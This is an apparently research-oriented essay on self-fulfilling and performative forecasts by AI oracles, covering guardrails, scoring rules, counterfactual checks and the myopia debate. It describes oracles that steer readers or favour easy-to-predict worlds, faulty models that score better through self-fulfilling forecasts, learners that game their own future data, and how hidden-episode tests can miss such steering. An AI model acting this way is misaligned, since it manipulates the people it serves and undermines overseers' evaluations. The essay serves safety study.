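In the second run, the model has data from one quarter with a published forecast and uses it to correct only the constant. By the third run, it has two such quarters, which are enough to recover the true line, and every forecast published from then on comes true. Repeated retraining on earnings alone also approaches 10.5, but more slowly, because that model has no record of what the oracle published. Each of the three runs can be perfectly consequence-invariant, and no run involves an attempt to raise earnings. This suits someone who wants a forecast that holds after publication, but the new data contain no quarter in which the company earned 6.

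New quarters without a forecast will appear only when the guardrail blocks one, and it doesn't block forecasts at random. Suppose it blocks them only for fragile banks, 30% of which suffer a run anyway. Suppose also that sturdy banks have a 5% chance of a run without a forecast and a 10% chance with one. A later Predictor might learn from the fragile banks that any bank without a forecast has a 30% chance of a run. Its guardrail would then compare 10% with 30% for a sturdy bank and allow the forecast, although publishing it doubles the risk.

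Recording why the guardrail withheld each forecast would help the next Predictor avoid this mistake. But if sturdy banks always get forecasts, the records will still include no examples of sturdy banks without them. The developers could withhold some harmless forecasts at random, but that would bring back the hidden episodes that the system was supposed to do without.

Repeated runs also increase the total risk, since the bound applies to each run separately. If each of 20 yearly runs had at most a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, the chance of getting at least one could be as high as 2%.

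### Is the unread world the wrong one?

Heitzig agrees with LawZero that an oracle should predict what happens after people read its answer. He objects that the hidden-answer world is the wrong one for anyone who reads the answer, and that people know this when they ask because they intend to read it.

In his startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. If an oracle tells the founder and her investors "40%", they lose some enthusiasm, and by his formula the chance falls to about 31%. An oracle that corrected its forecast to 31% would lower the chance to about 23%, and further corrections would lower it to 10%, where the forecast would match the actual chance. Anyone who planned around the original 40% would be misled.

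Heitzig attributes the proposal to ask only counterfactual questions to Fornasiere and colleagues and to an earlier paper by Bengio and others. He then considers what he calls its simplest version, in which the answer is deleted or has no effect. But Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, which assumes that the answer has its effect. The confusion is understandable because Fornasiere and colleagues cite Armstrong and O'Rorke's work on oracles, where the answer does stay hidden. Heitzig's objection applies to Armstrong and O'Rorke's design but not to the question Fornasiere and colleagues describe.

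Even for hidden answers, the objection shows only that a baseline is a bad forecast, and a baseline can still be useful. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine needs to know what would happen without it, even though that prediction no longer applies once they take it. Likewise, the founder's adviser could compare a 40% chance without a forecast with the 10% chance that repeated forecasting would lead to, and tell her not to ask for one. LawZero's guardrail relies on the same kind of comparison, since judging the risk of releasing an answer requires estimating what would happen if the answer were withheld.

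This reply works less well for the no-oracle world. The founder can decide not to consult an oracle, but she can't make oracles impossible, so the success rate of startups in that world doesn't describe the result of any choice she has.

### An answer made of many numbers

Heitzig argues that if an oracle picks one of the startup's self-fulfilling forecasts (10%, 80% or 90%), it makes a decision about the founder's life that she didn't ask it to make. He therefore wants the oracle to report a set of values determined by a rule.

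One simple rule would require only that the chance of success after the report be in the reported set. But the reports "10%" and "90%" both meet this requirement, and no set contained in both does, so the oracle would still have to choose. The report "anything from 0% to 100%" also meets it but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore makes the requirement stricter. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle reports the set C. Readers may decide to believe only part of the report, C′, and act as if that were the whole answer. The set must contain exactly the chances that can result from such readings:

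C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The oracle can build it by starting with the empty report, which leaves the startup with a 40% chance. Reporting 40% would lead to 31%, so the set now contains 31% and 40%. Readers could then believe either value or both, which adds 23% and 27%. Continuing this process produces a set that contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus separate values up to 40%.

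This set includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. The startup's tipping point is 80%, because a forecast between 10% and 80% leads to an actual figure lower than the forecast, while one between 80% and 90% leads to a higher one. Since the process starts at 40%, it never reaches the optimistic forecasts. His second rule, which gives 10% to 90%, avoids this by starting from the baseline together with all the self-fulfilling forecasts.

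His formula for the founder's reaction makes it possible to compare the effects of different reports. For a report whose range has midpoint m and width w,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g(p) is the chance of success after a single forecast p:

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The wider the report, the more the ambiguity pulls the startup back towards 40%.

| What the oracle reports | Chance of success afterwards |
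|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 40% | 22% |
| 10% to 90% | 41% |

If the answer has to be an interval, the smallest-set rule gives "10% to 40%". Both intervals in the table are correct, since the startup's chance of success after each report lies inside the reported range. But the startup is nearly twice as likely to succeed after the wider one. Heitzig calls the choice between his two rules a real modelling decision, and notes that the oracle has no discretion under either. The designers choose the rule, however, and in this example their choice matters to the founder almost as much as a choice between forecasts would.

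The wide interval also leaves the startup almost exactly where it would have been without an answer. This result assumes that people who get an ambiguous answer go back to what they would have done without one, and real founders may react differently. If the assumption holds, the oracle avoids choosing the founder's future mostly because it tells her very little.

### Scoring estimates instead of announcements

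Oesterheld and colleagues showed that proper scoring rules can fail when people read the same number that the oracle is scored on. Both newer designs avoid this problem by scoring a different number from the one people read. In Heitzig's version, a network estimates the chance of success after a given report, and a separate search uses these estimates to find the report that the rule requires. Once the report is fixed, the network's estimate can't change the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards the true probability for any number of possible outcomes.

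Heitzig notes that it is hard to reward honest set-valued forecasts with a proper scoring rule. His design also avoids this difficulty, because the network gives only single probabilities and the search turns them into a set.

The separation is incomplete, because the estimates affect which report is published. Suppose a Scaffold publishes whichever fixed point is closest to even odds. With accurate estimates for the bank, it publishes 60%, and the model gets a quadratic score of 0.52. If the model instead wrongly estimates, for every forecast above 10%, that a run would be less likely than announced, only 10% looks self-consistent. The Scaffold then publishes 10%, the chance of a run is in fact 10%, and the model scores 0.82. A model with the opposite fault, which makes 90% look like the only fixed point, also scores 0.82 and probably ruins the bank. Training produces no labels that could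 correct either model's mistakes, because the mistakes concern forecasts that the Scaffold never publishes.

Heitzig requires that no training signal pass back through the search's choice of report, so ordinary updates would not push a model towards either fault. Choosing between finished models by their public records would favour both faulty models over the honest one, because they score better. Consequence-invariant training forbids developers from choosing this way, but customers can still compare the records of rival products and buy the one with the better score. A company that wants to keep its customers may then design its next model to improve that score.

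The missing labels are a problem even if nobody selects for the wrong thing. The procedure for building the smallest set may need the reaction to every subset of the current set, so the number of values can grow from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. The oracle makes only one report, so the other reactions get no labels. Heitzig leaves this problem open. If the network missed the self-fulfilling forecasts of 80% and 90%, even his second rule would produce the report "10% to 40%". The startup's chance would then be 22% instead of 41%, and because 22% is inside the reported range, the outcome would appear to confirm the report.

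Developers could get these labels by randomly varying the oracle's reports, as with preset forecasts. They can issue a report of 10%, whereas they can't create a world without oracles. But the formula implies that if they gave that report to 100 startups like this one, about 10 would succeed, compared with 40 if the oracle had said nothing.

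## Checking an oracle when the true answer cannot be observed

Hudson and Treutlein warn that when nobody can verify the outcome, training may favour a counterfactual world that is easy to predict over the right one. Suppose the toy company would earn either 2 or 10 without oracles, with equal odds, because investors without forecasts are erratic. One oracle gives the best answer, 6, which has an average squared error of 16. Another predicts a calm economy in which the company always earns 9. Its actual average squared error would be 25, but it estimates its error as zero. A developer who had only the oracles' own error estimates would choose the second oracle.

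An oracle can have a good public record and still be wrong about a world without oracles. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that give a separate answer for each of several conditions. They call such a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every condition that can occur once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right about every condition that can't. "No oracle can exist" is a condition that can't occur once an oracle has published a forecast, so the oracle's record is not evidence that its answer for that condition is right.

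Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which policymakers choose whichever policy has the better forecast. Suppose distancing leads to an outbreak 20% of the time and doing nothing leads to one 95% of the time. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, policymakers choose distancing and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If the forecaster falsely claims that distancing leads to an outbreak 99% of the time, policymakers do nothing. The 95% forecast for doing nothing is correct and earns an expected score of 0.905, while the false forecast is never tested because distancing is never tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not, in general, elicit correct forecasts when forecasts influence decisions in this way. They propose other scores that do better, but these also require an observed outcome.

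### Hidden episodes kept for testing

The most direct check is to hold some hidden episodes out of training and compare the oracle's sealed answers with what happened. This tests whether the oracle predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer. If the company's earnings vary with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 labels has a standard error of 0.5, which is just enough to notice that the oracle is off by 1. At a 1% hiding rate, collecting those 16 labels takes about 1,600 questions, and the developer can't use the labels for training.

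Test episodes have the same faults as training episodes. If other oracles' forecasts have contaminated the training labels, they will have contaminated the test labels too, and the oracle will pass the test. It will also pass if earnings in hidden quarters are lower only because investors are waiting for a forecast.

Testing an oracle on its existing users can add another bias. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) considers predictions that influence the people in a sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. An oracle tested on its users could therefore seem accurate but be wrong about everyone else.

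### Small worlds without the oracle

A developer can also test the real oracle's training method in a simulated economy. The developer uses that method to train an oracle inside the simulation, leaves the version of the economy without oracles out of the training, and then scores the oracle on that version.

The result of a simulated economy depends on the programmer's rules for investors, so the developer should try many sets of rules, including some under which the published and hidden quarters look identical but the company earns 6 or 7 without oracles. The spread of errors shows how badly the method can fail. If it fails under most plausible rules, the developer should not trust it much in the real economy. Even a method that passes may do so only because the programmers built its assumptions into their rules.

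Researchers could also set up small markets with real people and leave the forecaster out of some of them. The participants would still come from a world with AI systems, so even the markets without the forecaster would not be samples of the no-oracle world.

### Withholding more and more forecasts

A developer can make oracle forecasts rarer in the real economy if the other companies that run oracles cooperate, though it can't remove oracles entirely. Suppose the company earns an average of 6.1 in hidden quarters when the oracles withhold 10% of their forecasts, 6.3 when they withhold 30%, and 6.5 when they withhold 50%. The developer can extend this trend, as in the comparison of markets with fewer oracle users, and a straight line reaches 7 at 100%. If the oracle predicts 5 for the no-oracle world, the difference would need a good explanation.

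The trend can mislead if the developer raises the share over several years. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that data usually change both because predictions influence the world and because the world drifts for other reasons. If the company's earnings grow by 0.3 a year anyway and the developer moves from 10% to 30% to 50% in successive years, the averages will be 6.1, 6.6 and 7.1. Extending the trend line to 100% then gives about 8.4, but the right figure for the third year is 7.6. Trying all three rates in the same year, on randomly chosen groups of similar companies, avoids this error.

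The straight line is still an assumption. Investors may keep waiting until forecasts have almost disappeared, and then most of the change would come after 50%. The line also ends at a world where oracles exist but give no forecasts, rather than a world without oracles.

### Answers that have to fit together

Inconsistent predictions can reveal some of an oracle's errors even when no one can observe the outcome. Suppose an oracle predicts a 30% chance of a bank run in the no-oracle world, but 20% if that world has a recession and 25% if it doesn't. The overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones, so at least one of the three predictions is wrong.

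Bengio and colleagues build their training process around removing inconsistencies of this sort. They argue that the constraints that make their Predictor accurate also make coordinated deception difficult, since a false answer has to agree with many others. This argument is more persuasive for lies than for simplifications. If an oracle adds 3 to the no-oracle earnings of each of Armstrong and O'Rorke's 26 companies, and 78 to their total, all its answers are wrong but consistent with each other. The calm economy would probably pass a consistency check more easily than the correct prediction, because it has fewer details to keep consistent.

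Their design also includes an Explainer, which makes consistency checks more useful by proposing intermediate statements that bear on a question. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and averages over them. For the company, one such statement might be that investors delay purchases when they expect a forecast. A developer can test that statement by telling some investors that a forecast is coming and others that it isn't, even though nobody can test the final answer.

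### Bounds on the missing answer

A developer who can't observe the true answer can still work out which answers are possible. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that need almost no assumptions. They use the observed average for cases with data and allow any value in the possible range for cases without data. Suppose earnings always lie between 0 and 25, as the 26 companies' baselines do. There are no data from the no-oracle world, so the company could earn anything from 0 to 25 there.

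The same method shows how much random hiding narrows the estimate. Suppose forecasts went unread in 1% of quarters, with average earnings of 6, and nobody knows why those forecasts went unread. If every forecast had gone unread, average earnings could have been anywhere from 0.06 to 24.81. If the unread quarters were instead chosen at random, they are a representative sample and the estimate is 6, subject to sampling error.

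Assumptions about the size of the effect narrow the range. If publication moves earnings by at most 2, a company that earned 7.8 after a published forecast would have earned between 5.8 and 9.8 without one. To apply this range to the no-oracle world, the developer must assume that the limit of 2 covers every effect oracles have on the company, including the effect of what investors do while they wait. An answer of 12 then fails, but answers of 6, 7 and 9 all pass.

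*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) pairs bounds with sensitivity analysis, which varies an untestable assumption to find where the conclusion changes. The answer of 6 can be correct only if oracles can change earnings by at least 1.8, and the answer of 12 only if they can change them by at least 4.2.

Data from other quarters can sometimes show that the limit is wrong. If the baseline is stable and the company earns 13.2 after a forecast of 15, that quarter gives a range of 11.2 to 15.2. This doesn't overlap with the earlier range of 5.8 to 9.8, so publication must have moved earnings by more than 2 in at least one of the two quarters. But if the developer had tried a forecast of 10 instead, the company would have earned 10.2, giving a range of 8.2 to 12.2. The developer would then have narrowed the baseline to between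 8.2 and 9.8 and seen no sign that the limit was wrong, even though the true baseline is 6.

Even a perfect experiment may only give bounds on the answer to a question about a particular past case. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) developed ways to compute these bounds for problems such as whether a product caused an injury. Suppose we randomly hide forecasts and find that 30% of banks suffer a run when nobody reads the forecast and 10% do when people read it. We want to know the chance that a bank which survived a published forecast would have failed without it. Between 20% and 30% of all banks fail only without a published forecast, because 30% fail without one and at most 10% fail either way. Dividing by the 90% that survive publication gives a chance between 22% and 33%, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range.

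A range of estimates can be enough for a decision. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail with a range of harm estimates could release an answer, block it or defer. Similarly, someone judging an oracle can rely on its answer when every value in the range would lead to the same choice, and otherwise hold off.

### Learners that make their own task easier

The calm economy exists only in the oracle's predictions, but a learner can also make the real world calmer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes early experiments on when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Krueger et al. call an incentive to cause such change hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

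In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent ignored the opportunity and so passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of success stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent.

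Another test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the algorithm to value only the present reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs even without a population. It usually repeats its last move, so its experience was mostly of cooperation following cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection following defection, which gives −0.5. Without the starting point that the researchers had chosen for these runs, Q-learning always learned to defect.

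Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. It brought the results of both tests close to normal, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a replacement after every step.

It did not work in their simulation of a news site, where recommendations changed both who visited and what visitors liked. The 20 learners with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary learners and changed the users more. When compared at the same accuracy, they changed users more only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the chance to influence users. The researchers built this influence into the simulation and called it an extremely crude picture of reality, so the results show that a training method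 can bring out this behavior but don't measure how often it occurs in real systems.

An oracle's published forecast could lead a company to sign fixed-price contracts, which would make next quarter's earnings easier to predict. Hidden quarters, in which the forecast is not published, don't prevent this, because the contracts steady earnings in those quarters too. Ordinary training updates don't reward the oracle for this effect. But if a developer trains several oracles on different markets and keeps the one with the lowest error, the selection favors oracles whose forecasts made earnings steadier, even if every label comes from a hidden quarter.

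*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys methods for models that have to work well on data their own predictions have changed. *MONA* (2025) deliberately uses short-sighted optimisation to mitigate multi-step reward hacking. Heitzig cites the 2020 experiments when raising the worry that an oracle could come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict.

### Does good training produce a short-sighted oracle?

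An oracle is myopic if it optimises only the accuracy of its current prediction. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is quite likely necessary for safety. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would score higher if people asked it easy questions in rapid succession, and one that minimised its total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either could use its current answer to influence what people ask later. A myopic oracle can still choose between self-fulfilling answers to the current question, so myopia is a weaker property than consequence-blindness.

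Good training scores don't prove that an oracle is myopic. If answers in training never affect later questions, a far-sighted oracle gains nothing by distorting them and gets the same scores as a myopic one. Hidden episodes during use are a somewhat better test. Whether an episode is hidden is drawn after the oracle answers, so an oracle that says 7 instead of 6 to influence its readers will sometimes be scored in a hidden episode and get a squared error of 1. But the test will probably miss an oracle that does this once in 10,000 questions, and it will miss one that steers its readers only when two answers are equally accurate.

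In the comments on Dai's 2019 post, Dai, Evan Hubinger and a reader named Ofer discussed whether training would favour myopia. Ofer described an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after a success and completely randomises it after a failure. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the surviving model will be one that succeeds in every later episode, which gives an advantage to models that use each episode to make the next one easier. Dai replied that gradient descent seems different because it computes its update from the current episode's error, so it should push the model away from sacrificing present accuracy for future gains.

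Hubinger described two ways training could produce a far-sighted model. Population-based training explicitly rewards performance across episodes, so the problem is what the developer selects for. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, but it could still produce a far-sighted model if such models are simpler or easier to find. He considered this second case, a failure of inner alignment, quite plausible.

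Dai doubted that this applied to gradient descent, because some of the model's parameters would presumably control how far ahead it optimizes, and training would keep adjusting them until it optimized no further than the current episode. Hubinger answered that a system acting in the real world has no clear boundary between episodes, so a model that has learned to optimize for later steps might continue to do so after the episode ends. Dai pointed out that an oracle trained on labelled answers needn't have any later steps to optimize for. Ofer eventually withdrew his claim that the argument applied to gradient descent, though he thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

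The 2020 experiments fit this discussion fairly well, since gradient descent passed and population-based training failed. The convergence results of Oesterheld and colleagues support the same conclusion because they also cover repeated gradient descent. Dai's argument therefore seems the stronger one for a simple oracle trained on labelled answers. It is weaker for a language model that has also had reinforcement learning on long tasks, where looking ahead earned the reward. None of this evidence comes from a model that understands its own training and could behave well for that reason.

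### Looking inside the model

Since a myopic and a far-sighted oracle can give identical answers in every test, the remaining option is to examine how the model produces them. According to Hudson and Treutlein, it might represent the real world accurately, including itself, and use that knowledge to answer a question about another world, or it might wrongly represent the real world as one where nobody will ever read its answer. They consider the false representation safer, because a model that doesn't recognise its influence has no incentive to use it or to prefer a counterfactual that is easy to predict.

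They also consider the false picture much harder to produce. Developers would need strong tools to find and remove the model's representation of itself, and removing it might make the model less capable. Censoring the training data instead would mean leaving out every clue, even one as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. Hudson and Treutlein wrote in early 2023 that existing methods could neither guarantee nor evaluate myopia.

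In a more modest inspection, the developer would look for the part of the model that represents whether oracles exist. If switching that part off leaves the answer for the company at 6, the model may not be using the condition, or it may predict that oracles make no difference to hidden quarters. If the answer changes to 7, the model is using the condition, but the developer still can't tell whether 7 is right.
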